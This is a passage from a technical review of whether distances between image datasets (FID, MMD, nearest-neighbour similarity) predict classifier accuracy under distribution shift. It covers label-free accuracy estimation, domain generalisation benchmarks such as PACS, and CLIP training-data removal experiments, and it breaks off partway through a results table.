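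For photographs, they took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it to sort pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, into 12 classes. They then cut the objects out of COCO images held out from training, pasted them onto patches of another photograph, and applied three of six alterations (contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and a shift in position). Every image kept its label because these changes didn't affect which class the object belonged to. Repeating this with other backgrounds and other combinations of alterations gave them 1,600 datasets. They made another 3,000 datasets in the same way from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for a small digit classifier.

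Each dataset's distance from the training images is the Fréchet distance between their features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. It therefore measures how much the images differ in this classifier's features, which may not match how different they look to a person or how much they differ in the Inception features used for FID. In both experiments, Spearman ρ between distance and accuracy was about −0.91.

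Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line to these points and used it to predict accuracy on five real datasets. They also trained a small neural network that took three inputs: the distance, the mean of the features and a compressed version of their covariance. As the simplest baseline, they counted a prediction as correct whenever the classifier gave it a probability above 0.7.

| Real test set | Actual accuracy | Line on Fréchet distance | Neural regression | Share of predictions above 0.7 |
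|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 10.1% |
| USPS (scanned digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% | 43.6% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 90.2% |

The line's root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does, was 9.9 points on the digits and 8.6 on the photographs. The neural regression reduced these errors to 1.5 and 3.0. Counting confident predictions gave an error of 1.5 on the photographs but 18.1 on the digits. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the error to 7.0 on the photographs and 25.6 on the digits, and choosing the right threshold requires labels.

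The line ranked the three photograph sets in the reverse of their actual order. It predicted the highest accuracy on Pascal and the lowest on Caltech, but the classifier did worst on Pascal and best on Caltech. Because the line predicts lower accuracy at greater distance, its predictions also show that Pascal was the closest to COCO and Caltech the furthest. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and Pascal and ImageNet were almost equally distant. The line was wrong about Caltech because Caltech's pictures show one prominent object against a plain background, which makes them very unlike COCO's cluttered scenes but also easier to classify. Deng and Zheng suggest that the neural regression was more accurate because the shifted datasets used to fit it may have included some with plain backgrounds and high accuracy.

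They also altered the photograph sets with operations they had not used for fitting, such as cutting out patches and shearing the image. The classifier's accuracy fell each time. The line predicted this accuracy reasonably well on the original and altered versions of Pascal and ImageNet, but not on any version of Caltech. So the line could predict the effect of a new alteration to a familiar kind of photograph, but not the effect of a difference in how people had composed the photographs.

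### From synthetic shifts to natural ones

Five real datasets could not show how general this problem was. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested it more widely, with 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They sorted the shifted datasets into groups that had as little as possible in common:

- The first synthetic group had 11 kinds of corruption, among them noise, fog, snow and JPEG compression.
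- The second synthetic group had eight other kinds, mostly blurs.
- The natural group had six datasets: three versions of ImageNet-V2, which repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, plus video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

For each classifier, a line relating distance to accuracy gap was fitted on the first synthetic group and used to predict accuracy on the other groups. Each classifier needed its own line because Fréchet distance and MMD correlated very weakly with the gap when all 12 classifiers were pooled. The correlation was much higher for ResNet-18 alone.

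They compared the distances with two quantities that come from the classifier's output. Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted class, and average confidence (AC) is its mean over a dataset:

AC(D) = (1/|D|) Σₓ maxₖ pₖ(x)

Here pₖ(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k for image x. If predictions made with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level, average confidence would equal accuracy. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the estimate tends to be too high. Guillory and colleagues therefore proposed the difference of confidences (DoC) between source and target:

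DoC(S, T) = AC(S) − AC(T)

Suppose a classifier is right on 76% of held-out source images with an average confidence of 80%, and its average confidence on the target images is 62%. Average confidence alone predicts 62% accuracy on the target. The difference of confidences is 18 points. Subtracting it from the source accuracy predicts 58%, which corrects for the four points of overconfidence on the source. But overconfidence may grow as images differ more from the source. If accuracy fell by 1.2 points for every point of lost confidence on the shifts used for fitting, the predicted gap is 21.6 points and the predicted accuracy is 54.4%. The table below reports this fitted version, with mean absolute error in percentage points.

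| Method | Other synthetic shifts | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss of accuracy | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence, no fitting | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

On unfamiliar corruptions, all the distances in the table worked well. Fréchet distance tied with difference of confidences for the lowest error, so tests on corrupted images alone would have given no reason to prefer one to the other. On natural shifts, the error of Fréchet distance nearly tripled, and both it and MMD did worse than average confidence, which doesn't need to be fitted on other shifts. Both still did better than assuming no loss of accuracy, which would have been off by 23.4 points. The MMD here was the distance between the mean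 feature vectors, so a richer kernel might have done better. The methods ranked much the same on natural shifts when neural networks replaced the straight lines.

The proxy A-distance gave worse predictions on natural shifts than assuming no accuracy loss, even though, with all classifiers pooled, it correlated better with the natural accuracy gaps than Fréchet distance did. The distance was related to the accuracy gaps on natural shifts, but the relation differed from the one for corruptions. A correlation computed on natural shifts measures how well some line would fit them, but a forecaster who has seen only corrupted images doesn't know which line to use.

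Guillory and colleagues also fitted on the natural datasets and tested on the two synthetic groups, and the methods ranked differently than in the main comparison. Fréchet distance was off by 5.6 and 4.5 points, and difference of confidences by 7.0 and 9.6. The natural and synthetic lines for Fréchet distance must therefore be fairly close together over the range of distances that the corrupted datasets cover. So Fréchet distance's failure on natural shifts comes either from natural datasets that lie far from any line or from distances at which the two lines are further apart.

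Difference of confidences roughly halved the error of average confidence on each natural dataset, but its error on sketches and renditions was still larger than that of average confidence on the photographic sets. It made predictions worse for two kinds of blur. It also gave no improvement for a classifier trained with two methods that distort images heavily, probably because corruptions had become a poor guide to its behaviour on unfamiliar images.

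No method predicted accuracy on ImageNet-A well. The dataset consists of unaltered photographs, but its makers used a classifier's predictions to select images that such networks get wrong. Accuracy on it was about 87 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Predictions from difference of confidences were off by 38.9 points, or 29.2 after fitting on natural shifts, while those from Fréchet distance were off by 69.1 even after that fitting. The proxy A-distance had an error above 100 points, which is possible only because a straight line can predict accuracies outside the range from 0 to 100%. Selecting images by a classifier's mistakes changes accuracy directly, and it need not move the images far in feature space.

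Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations*, found a similar contrast on smaller images. Their classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, and they fitted their predictors on 800 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. They then tested the predictors on CIFAR-C, 30 datasets made with alterations not used in the fitting, and CIFAR-F, 20 datasets of Flickr images, one for each year from 2001 to 2020. The predictor based on Fréchet distance had a root mean squared error of 1.94 points on CIFAR-C and 7.66 on CIFAR-F. For digits, its error was 3.30 on altered house numbers and 11.91 on numbers cropped from stock photographs.

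This time the error of the confidence-based estimate also rose, from 1.54 points on CIFAR-C to 7.41 on CIFAR-F, almost as high as that of Fréchet distance. The error of the researchers' own method, which describes a dataset by histograms, cluster centres and outlying samples of its features, rose from 1.28 to 7.02. They suspect that synthetic targets are easier because the shifts used for fitting are synthetic too, and altered images resemble one another even when the particular alterations differ. If so, the low errors on CIFAR-C partly reflect how similar the targets were to the fitting shifts, and are weaker evidence of how well distance predicts accuracy in general.

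### Equal distances, unequal accuracies

Fréchet distance can also fail to predict accuracy when all the shifts are synthetic. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested one CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to the test images at five levels of severity. Two of the resulting datasets had almost the same Fréchet distance from the training images, 223.36 and 224.04, but the classifier was right on 61.06% of images in the first and 46.99% in the second. Another two had similar MMD distances, 87.63 and 88.35, but accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%. The researchers concluded that distance does not reliably indicate accuracy, and proposed measuring how far apart the predicted classes lie in feature space instead.

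In the same paper, however, Fréchet distance ranked the datasets by error almost perfectly over all the corruptions and severities, with a Spearman ρ of 0.964 for this classifier and 0.970 on average over three classifiers. This is compatible with a 14-point difference at equal distance because each collection of corruptions varies in both type and severity.

Making a corruption more severe moves the features further from the training data and usually lowers accuracy, so datasets that differ only in severity lie along a curve on which accuracy falls as distance grows. Different kinds of corruption follow different curves because some change the features that separate the classes, while others mostly change features that the classifier hardly uses, like brightness in the earlier toy example.

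Distance can correlate strongly with accuracy even when datasets at the same distance differ widely in accuracy. Suppose that blur and noise each produce datasets at distances 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250. From a starting accuracy of 95%, blur lowers accuracy by 0.1 points per unit of distance and noise by 0.2, giving 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70% under blur and 85, 75, 65, 55 and 45% under noise. Within each kind, ρ is −1, and over all ten datasets it is −0.83. Most readers would call −0.83 a strong correlation, but the two accuracies at a distance of 200 are 20 points apart.

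The best single line through all ten data points falls by 0.15 points per unit, with a mean absolute error of 7.5 points. A line fitted only on blur overestimates performance on noise every time, by 15 points on average. Anyone who fits a line on one type of shift to forecast another is making this kind of prediction.

CIFAR-10-C has five severities of every corruption, so much of its variation is in severity, which distance captures well. Deng and Zheng's altered datasets also varied in how badly the images were disrupted, though not in set levels. Natural datasets rarely form a series of increasing severity. Sketches, for example, are not a stronger version of video frames, and the slope between distance and accuracy may differ for each natural dataset.

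Natural datasets also differ from the source in more ways than altered copies do. An altered copy of a test set contains the same objects in the same proportions as the original. A newly collected dataset has different objects, framing and backgrounds, and often a different mix of classes, all of which can change the mean and covariance of the features. Guillory and colleagues removed the effect of missing classes by comparing each target only with source images from the classes it contained. But a distance cannot distinguish the remaining differences that make images harder to classify from those, like Caltech's plain backgrounds, that make them easier.

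### A larger set of natural shifts

The early natural tests used between 5 and 20 datasets. In *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) assembled 180 datasets, all with the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They found 95 by searching seven image sites for each class in particular colours, and another 48 by adding "cartoon" to the searches. An image generator produced the other 37 from prompts for ordinary photographs, cartoons and odd subjects such as an origami animal. For comparison, they used 188 corrupted datasets from the CIFAR family.

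The Spearman ρ between Fréchet distance and accuracy was −0.93 on the corrupted datasets and −0.81 on the new ones. With enough variety among the targets, distance from the training data still separated easier datasets from harder ones, though less reliably. The new datasets covered a wider range of distances, which tends to strengthen a correlation, so the difference between the two values may understate how much the relation weakened.

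Unlike the earlier teams, these researchers predicted accuracy on each dataset from a line fitted to the other 179 in the same collection. Natural targets were therefore predicted from natural shifts, which removes the mismatch between synthetic and natural images. Averaged over 40 classifiers, predictions from Fréchet distance had a mean absolute error of 6.0 points on the corrupted datasets and 7.4 on the new ones. For difference of confidences, the errors were 3.8 and 6.8 points. Errors thus remained large even when the fitting shifts came from the same collection as the target.

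The overall averages hide a good deal of variation between kinds of image:

| Kind of dataset | Fréchet distance | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and colour search | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Cartoon search | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| Generated photographs | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| Generated cartoons | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Generated odd subjects | 6.0 | 9.3 |

Confidence was clearly more accurate only on the keyword searches and the generated photographs. Fréchet distance was more accurate on the other three kinds, though only slightly so for the cartoons from search engines. Confidence was therefore not consistently better on natural shifts. Fréchet distance had its largest error on the generated photographs. Sun and colleagues note that such images often show large, distinct objects and are relatively easy to recognise, so this may be the same problem as with Caltech, where the images are unlike the source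 but not difficult.

Distance can also be used only to rank datasets by closeness. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance? (2025)* tests whether one variant of ImageNet is closer to the original than another. It uses a normalised MMD on ResNet-50 features, and the results agreed with the order of the variants by accuracy gap. Plain MMD detected real differences in closeness less often. These results don't conflict with MMD's poor results in 2021, because Guillory and colleagues were trying to predict the size of the gap.

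### Newer classifiers

Repeating the comparison on newer networks has not settled which approach is better. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared AutoEval and difference of confidences on five image classifiers, including ConvNeXt-Tiny, a design from 2022, and two small vision transformers. AutoEval was off by 11.8 points on average and difference of confidences by 16.6, the reverse of the order Guillory and colleagues found on natural shifts. However, AutoEval in its fuller form also uses the mean and covariance of the features, so the result doesn't directly compare Fréchet distance with confidence.

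Both methods were baselines for a new estimator, which had an average error of 3.8 points. It uses three distances measured on the classifier's hidden features, including a Fréchet distance. A small network learns from many other classifiers how these distances relate to accuracy, then adapts to a new classifier using labelled shifted data. If the result holds elsewhere, much of the error in the earlier studies came from the line used to convert distance into accuracy, and less came from the distances. The adaptation step still needs labelled shifts that resemble the target closely enough, which was also the difficulty in 2021.

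Even these classifiers are small for 2026, and older designs remain common in such tests. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation (2026)*, for example, tests a label-free estimator on both natural and synthetic shifts, but its CIFAR experiments use ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which date from 2015 and 2016. The relation between distance and accuracy in these studies may therefore be stronger or weaker for models pretrained on hundreds of millions of images, because much of the test data meant to be unfamiliar may resemble their training data.

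A hospital may care less about accuracy than about sensitivity (the share of actual cases that a classifier finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are right). *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models (2026)* used difference of confidences to predict both measures on synthetic CIFAR-10 shifts. The basic version was off by 26.4 points on average, and a version that treated each class separately was off by 14.0, even though synthetic shifts had been the easy case for predicting accuracy.

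## Tests on unseen visual styles

Leave-one-out tests like those on PACS belong to a field called domain generalisation. Researchers hope that a model trained on guitars in paintings, cartoons and sketches will learn what these have in common and so recognise a guitar in a photograph. The model may not train on any target images, and researchers choose between models by their accuracy on held-out source images. Transfer learning allows further training on the target, and domain adaptation allows training on unlabelled target images.

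### A negative result on PACS

Alhamoud and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against visual similarity as a predictor. For each held-out PACS style, they measured its distance from the three training styles using FID and R-FID, a variant designed to be harder to distort with tiny pixel changes. They then compared these distances with how much of the classifier's robustness carried over to the new style.

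Their measure of robustness was the certified radius, the size of change to an image below which the prediction provably stays the same. To calculate it, they classified up to 100,000 randomly disturbed copies of each image and averaged the results. If the disturbance is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is the averaged score of the top class, p₂ is the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64, so a change to the pixels smaller than that cannot alter the prediction. A similar calculation works for geometric changes. If the random disturbance is a rotation, for example, the radius is a range of angles.

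The average certified radius usually falls when a classifier is tested on a new style. Photographs were the furthest from their source styles, with an FID of 34.3 and an R-FID of 87.7, yet robustness transferred to them best. For translation, which shifts the picture sideways or up and down, the average radius was larger on photographs than on the source styles (a drop of −0.1). The pattern was the same for scaling, and an appendix reports similar results for pixel noise, rotation, affine distortion and a family of smooth warps. Alhamoud and colleagues concluded that neither FID nor R-FID predicts generalisation, and called for distribution measures that do.

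The six kinds of change all use the same four targets and distances, so they are not independent tests. The conclusion also comes from comparing curves, not from a correlation coefficient. With only four targets, a distance unrelated to generalisation would put the best target furthest away one time in four.

A classifier can also be accurate without being robust. In another experiment in the same paper, Alhamoud and colleagues trained PACS classifiers in three ways and attacked them with small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels. Ordinary training gave 80.2% accuracy on the unseen style without an attack, but only 0.3% under attack. Training on attacked images gave 75.3% and 56.7%, and a stronger form of this training gave 72.3% and 58.0%. The most accurate method was the least robust, so a distance that fails to predict robustness could still predict accuracy. For photographs, though,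 FID is no better at predicting accuracy, because they are also the PACS style on which ordinary classifiers are most accurate.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured an FID of 209.68 between ImageNet and the PACS sketches. In the study by Alhamoud and colleagues, the FID between each style and its sources was at most 34.3, even for sketches. The two teams compared different pairs of image sets, but such a large difference suggests that they also calculated FID differently.

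The mix of images in PACS may also have exaggerated the distance to photographs. PACS has only 1,670 photographs, against 3,929 sketches, and small samples tend to inflate FID. Sketches also make up almost half of the training images when photographs are the target.

### What the network learned beforehand

A more serious objection is that the classifiers had probably been trained on ImageNet photographs before PACS, as the networks in the attack experiments had. Alhamoud and colleagues state only that they followed DomainBed, the standard test software for this field, in using a ResNet-50 for the certified networks. DomainBed normally starts that network from ImageNet weights, so the certified networks very likely started there too. If so, photographs were far from the three training styles but close to the pretraining images.

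*NICO++* (2022), which shares several authors with the Yu paper, had already raised this problem, describing ImageNet as in effect an extension of the photograph domain in PACS. Yu and colleagues tested how much it matters by taking a pretrained ResNet-50 and training either the last layer alone, which kept the pretrained features unchanged, or the whole network, which let it learn new features from the source styles. The table gives accuracy on each held-out PACS style.

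| Training | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 97.7% | 71.8% | 53.8% | 45.9% |
| Whole network | 97.4% | 86.1% | 80.4% | 77.1% |

Learning new features from paintings, cartoons and sketches did not improve accuracy on photographs, whereas learning them from the other three styles raised accuracy on sketches by 31 points. Yu and colleagues describe this as leakage of test information. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model applies what it learns from the source styles to an unseen one, but the score on photographs mostly reflects what the network had learned before it was trained on those styles.

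They also measured FID from ImageNet to the PACS styles. It was 128 for paintings, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches, and accuracy with the whole network trained falls in the same order. OfficeHome has pictures of everyday objects in four styles. FID from ImageNet was 57 for ordinary photographs (75.7% accuracy), 62 for art (61.1%), 78 for product pictures (73.9%) and 92 for clip art (51.1%), which gives a Spearman ρ of −0.8 between FID and accuracy. So FID may order targets reasonably well when measured from the pretraining images, even if it fails when measured from the source styles. But this rests on very few targets, and it doesn't work across benchmarks. OfficeHome art is much closer to ImageNet than PACS paintings are, but accuracy on it is 25 points lower, no doubt partly because OfficeHome has 65 classes and PACS has seven.

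Yu and colleagues recommend starting from self-supervised weights, which come from training on images without labels, or from no pretraining at all. With one set of self-supervised weights, accuracy was still much higher on photographs (95.4%) than on paintings (84.8%). This gap is expected because those weights also come from ImageNet photographs, so leaving out the labels removes only part of the leak.

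Training from scratch removes all of it, but PACS is too small for that to work well, so Yu and colleagues used DomainNet, which has about 587,000 images in six styles. The table compares networks that started from self-supervised weights with networks trained from scratch for more steps.

| Held-out style | Self-supervised start | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Real photographs | 54.8% | 42.9% |
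| Sketches | 46.6% | 40.8% |
| Paintings | 46.5% | 37.2% |
| Infographics | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Quick drawings | 12.7% | 12.8% |

Pretraining helped most on photographs, by 12 points, and not at all on quick drawings. This supports the leakage explanation, but photographs were the second-easiest style even without pretraining, so some styles seem to be easier for unrelated reasons. Quick drawings, for example, are rough doodles that may leave out much of what identifies an object.

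The problem is greater for models pretrained on pictures from the web, which include paintings, cartoons and sketches. Teterwak and colleagues found exact copies of benchmark images in the pretraining data of a CLIP model. With no training on PACS, that model classified 97.0% of PACS images correctly by matching each picture to the closest class name. Ordinary training on three styles reduced its accuracy on the fourth to 85.2%, and training on the target style itself gave only 97.2%. When a model does this well without training on the source styles, their distance from the target style can explain almost nothing.

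Similarity to pretraining images only weakly predicted which answers were right. A much better predictor was a score for how closely the pretrained model already matches an image to its correct class name. Teterwak and colleagues used this score to divide the benchmarks into well-matched and poorly matched images. One of the strongest training methods scored 98.1% on the well-matched images in PACS and 87.8% on the poorly matched ones. In OfficeHome, it scored 90.7% and 60.0%. The score can't predict accuracy on unlabelled images, because calculating it requires the correct label. The result does suggest that generalisation depends on how well the model learned from similar pictures, and not only on whether it saw any.

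### Changing the source styles

Pretraining can't explain everything, because accuracy on photographs also depends on the styles used for training. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) reports accuracy after ordinary training on each possible pair of PACS styles:

| Target | Training styles and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | paintings + cartoons 99.3%; paintings + sketches 98.4%; cartoons + sketches 80.7% |
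| Paintings | photographs + cartoons 92.5%; photographs + sketches 91.9%; cartoons + sketches 88.9% |
| Cartoons | paintings + sketches 83.0%; photographs + paintings 74.9%; photographs + sketches 74.1% |
| Sketches | photographs + cartoons 74.4%; paintings + cartoons 74.2%; photographs + paintings 69.8% |

Much of this fits the idea that similarity helps. Accuracy on photographs is nearly perfect when the sources include paintings and almost 20 points lower when they don't. Paintings are probably the most photograph-like of the other styles. Accuracy on sketches is also higher when the sources include cartoons.

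For cartoons, paintings and sketches together are much better training data than either paired with photographs, so how much a style helps depends on which other style it is paired with. Measuring each source style's distance to the target separately would miss this. The results also don't show how well any particular distance metric would predict accuracy, because they don't include measured distances.

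Photographs are an easier target than sketches with every pair of sources, even when the sources for photographs are cartoons and sketches. But for photographs, more similar sources do seem to work better. FID could therefore help someone choose training data for one of the four targets even if it fails to rank them by difficulty.

### Adding a distance to source accuracy

FID is the same for every classifier, so it can't rank them on a new style. Besides testing the theoretical bound, Vedantam and colleagues looked for measures that can rank them. For each combination of dataset and training domains, they trained 100 networks with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate. The measures included MMD on each network's features, the uncertainty of its predictions, and its sensitivity to small changes in the pixels.

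They tested each measure alone and together with source error. For the combined test, they fitted

target error ≈ α × (source error) + β × (measure)

either with one pair of coefficients α and β for all datasets and domains, or with a separate pair for each combination. The table gives the Spearman ρ between predicted and actual target error, and the R² with separate coefficients. For source error, the values are for source error alone.

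| Measure | ρ, alone | ρ, one formula | ρ, separate formulas | R², separate formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.712 | – | – | 0.608 |
| How well a classifier separates the domains | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.753 | 0.656 |
| Distance d from the bound, single-source version | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 | 0.662 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 | 0.766 |
| MMD, means and covariances | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 | 0.710 |
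| Uncertainty on target images | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 | 0.710 |
| Sensitivity to pixel changes | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 | 0.741 |

Source error alone accounts for about 61% of the variation in target error. With separate formulas, adding Gaussian MMD raises this to about 77%, which explains two-fifths of the remaining variation. The distance between domains therefore contains information that source error lacks. No other measure in the table adds as much as Gaussian MMD.

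However, that information is hard to use. With a single formula for all cases, adding Gaussian MMD makes the ranking worse, lowering ρ from 0.712 to 0.560. The same MMD evidently corresponds to different errors on different domains, as blur and noise had different slopes in the earlier example. Fitting a separate formula for each case solves this, but it requires labelled images from the target, which a forecaster doesn't have. Only the distance based on means and covariances improved the ranking under a single formula, raising ρ by just 0.021.

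Vedantam and colleagues conclude that low divergence between domains is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. They also list MMD among the good predictors, but this is justified only for the version with separate formulas. Some of the other promising results come mainly from the rotated digits. Sensitivity to pixel changes had a ρ of about 0.83 on the digits but close to zero on PACS and VLCS. Uncertainty on target images was a better predictor than source error on the digits, but on PACS its ρ was 0.662, compared with 0.732 for source error.

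### Newer measures on the same benchmarks

Two papers from 2026 try to improve on these distances, though both allow the model to train on target images. *RADAR* (Cadet, Nowak and Chin, 2026) presents a measure for choosing which other style to add when labelled images in the target style are already available. The measure follows an image's features through the layers of a pretrained network. At each step, it compares the image with another from the same style and with one from the candidate style, recording angles and relative distances. The candidate counts as close if the two sets of comparisons have similar distributions.

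Cadet and colleagues tested their measure by training small classifiers on the target style plus one other and recording how much the added style helped. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, some using text instead of images, their measure was the best available in six and outside the top three in three. They report that it works particularly well when styles either blend smoothly into one another or are cleanly separated. PACS has only three candidate styles for each target, so even a perfect ranking there would be weak evidence.

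Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, study domain adaptation on OfficeHome, DomainNet and two other benchmarks. Like Hanneke and Kpotufe, they argue that a symmetric distance is unsuitable, and they propose a score that uses the source labels. They average the feature vectors in each source class. For each target image, they then take the distances d₁ and d₂ to the nearest and second-nearest averages and calculate (d₂ − d₁)/d₂. The target's score is the mean over its images.

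An image that is 0.2 from the nearest class and 0.5 from the next scores 0.6, while an image at distances of 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.2. The score depends on whether target images fall clearly into one class, so a style can be far from the source and still score well. Diniz and colleagues report that the score correlates strongly with accuracy after adaptation. Its weakness is that they have to treat the nearest class as the correct one. If the features of sketched horses lie close to those of photographed dogs, the score will be high and the classifier will be wrong.

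## Distance to the nearest training image

A model pretrained on web images has usually seen almost every visual style, but mostly photographs. The distance between its whole training set and a set of sketches would therefore be large, even if the model had learned from millions of sketches. Some researchers instead compare each test image only with the training image that resembles it most.

They usually measure resemblance by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

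cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The nearest-neighbour similarity of a test image t is the highest cosine similarity between t and any image x in the training set D:

s(t) = max over x in D of cos(f(t), f(x))

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, and s(t) is the cosine similarity between f(t) and the embedding of the training image nearest to test image t. The closest cosine distance between a test set and a training set is 1 minus the average of s(t) over the test images. If three test images have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the distance is 0.3.

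Test images can each be close to a training image even when the two sets are far apart overall. Suppose images have a single feature, with every photograph at 0 and every sketch at 10, and use plain distance instead of cosine. If the training set is 95% photographs and 5% sketches, and the test set is all sketches, the averages of the two sets are 9.5 apart and the optimal transport distance is also 9.5, but every test sketch has a training image at distance 0. Now swap the sets, so that the model trains only on sketches and is tested on mostly photographs. The average distance to the nearest training image rises to 9.5, while the other two distances stay the same. The nearest-neighbour measure therefore depends on the direction of transfer, as Hanneke and Kpotufe argued any description of transfer must.

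The measure scores each test image, so researchers can use it to look for individual errors as well as to compare datasets or choose a training set. However, it ignores labels, and a single training sketch counts as much as a million similar ones. Adding training images can never increase the distance, so the measure cannot detect harm from irrelevant data.

### Removing CLIP's closest training images

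CLIP, which classifies a picture by matching it to the closest class name, does unusually well on sketches and other renditions, perhaps because it learned from very similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They used six test sets with ImageNet's classes, including ImageNet-Sketch (about 51,000 sketches) and ImageNet-R (30,000 artistic renditions).

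Accuracy rose with similarity. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of about 0.38, and 69% of those with a near-copy in LAION. The other test sets showed the same pattern, as did photographs of celebrities and birds.

This correlation alone doesn't show that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, since ordinary-looking pictures may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web. The researchers therefore removed training images and retrained CLIP. They first dropped near-duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images and hardly changed accuracy. They then deleted 50, 100 or 150 million of the remaining images, either at random or starting with those most or least like the test set.

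Accuracy fell much faster when the most similar images were deleted first than when images were deleted at random. Deleting the 100 million images least like the sketches raised accuracy on the sketches from 48.6% to 50.2%. At least in this case, it seems reasonable for the measure to ignore distant training images.

To check whether the images most like ImageNet's were better training data for any purpose, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the same models on handwritten digits and house numbers, which look very different from ImageNet pictures. Deleting those images from the training data improved accuracy in several cases, so the images helped on particular test sets but not on all of them.

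These deletions were crude, since they removed up to three quarters of the data. The main experiment was more selective. The researchers added ImageNet's training images to LAION and found each test image's closest match in ImageNet. They then deleted every LAION image closer to the test image than that match. For example, if a sketch's closest match in ImageNet had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. Afterwards, each test image was exactly as close to the new training set as to ImageNet alone. The table gives CLIP's accuracy after each removal.

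| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (201 million in total) | 0 | 50.21% | 72.90% | 68.66% |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.78% | 69.35% | 68.34% |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.92% | 69.48% | 68.71% |
| Closest to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.12% | 67.88% | 68.05% |

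Removing the images closest to the sketches, about 4% of the data, lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. For each of the four test sets of photographs, the same procedure removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy on that set by less than half a point.

ImageNet classifiers that correctly label about 68% of ordinary photographs would be expected to label only about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP reached 44.8%, although its nearest training images were no closer to the sketches than those of the ImageNet classifiers. The researchers concluded that similarity contributes to CLIP's performance but is not the main factor, and that the scale and diversity of its training data probably matter more.

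However, the experiment matched only the closest image. After the removal, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to some sketch was above 90% of the permitted maximum, while ImageNet had about 131,000. A model can probably learn more from many fairly similar images than from one. Some of the 30-point difference may therefore be due to similarity that a nearest-neighbour score doesn't measure.

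The results could also depend on the network used to measure similarity, which was itself a CLIP model. A larger CLIP network gave similar scores, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the test sets. This suggests that the network's size has little effect on the scores, but testing a different kind of network would have been a stronger check.

### Removing a whole style

The selective removal deleted a LAION sketch only if it was very close to a test image, so sketches of other subjects and looser sketches of the same subjects stayed. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), largely the same group (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues) set out to remove the whole style.

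They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions. Natural images, mostly photographs, keep fine texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, simplify or flatten it. The classifiers could also label an image ambiguous. With the classifiers at a strict setting, they found that at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions. Of the images left after the earlier removal for all six test sets, at least 6.4% were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. The 2023 models had therefore learned from millions of renditions.

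In the follow-up, the researchers trained new CLIP models on three sets of 57 million images each. The first held only natural images, the second had renditions in place of 13 million of these, and the third was a random sample of LAION. The researchers also removed test images of the wrong style, because several standard test sets turned out to contain a mix of styles. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of natural images and seven sets of renditions.

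| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
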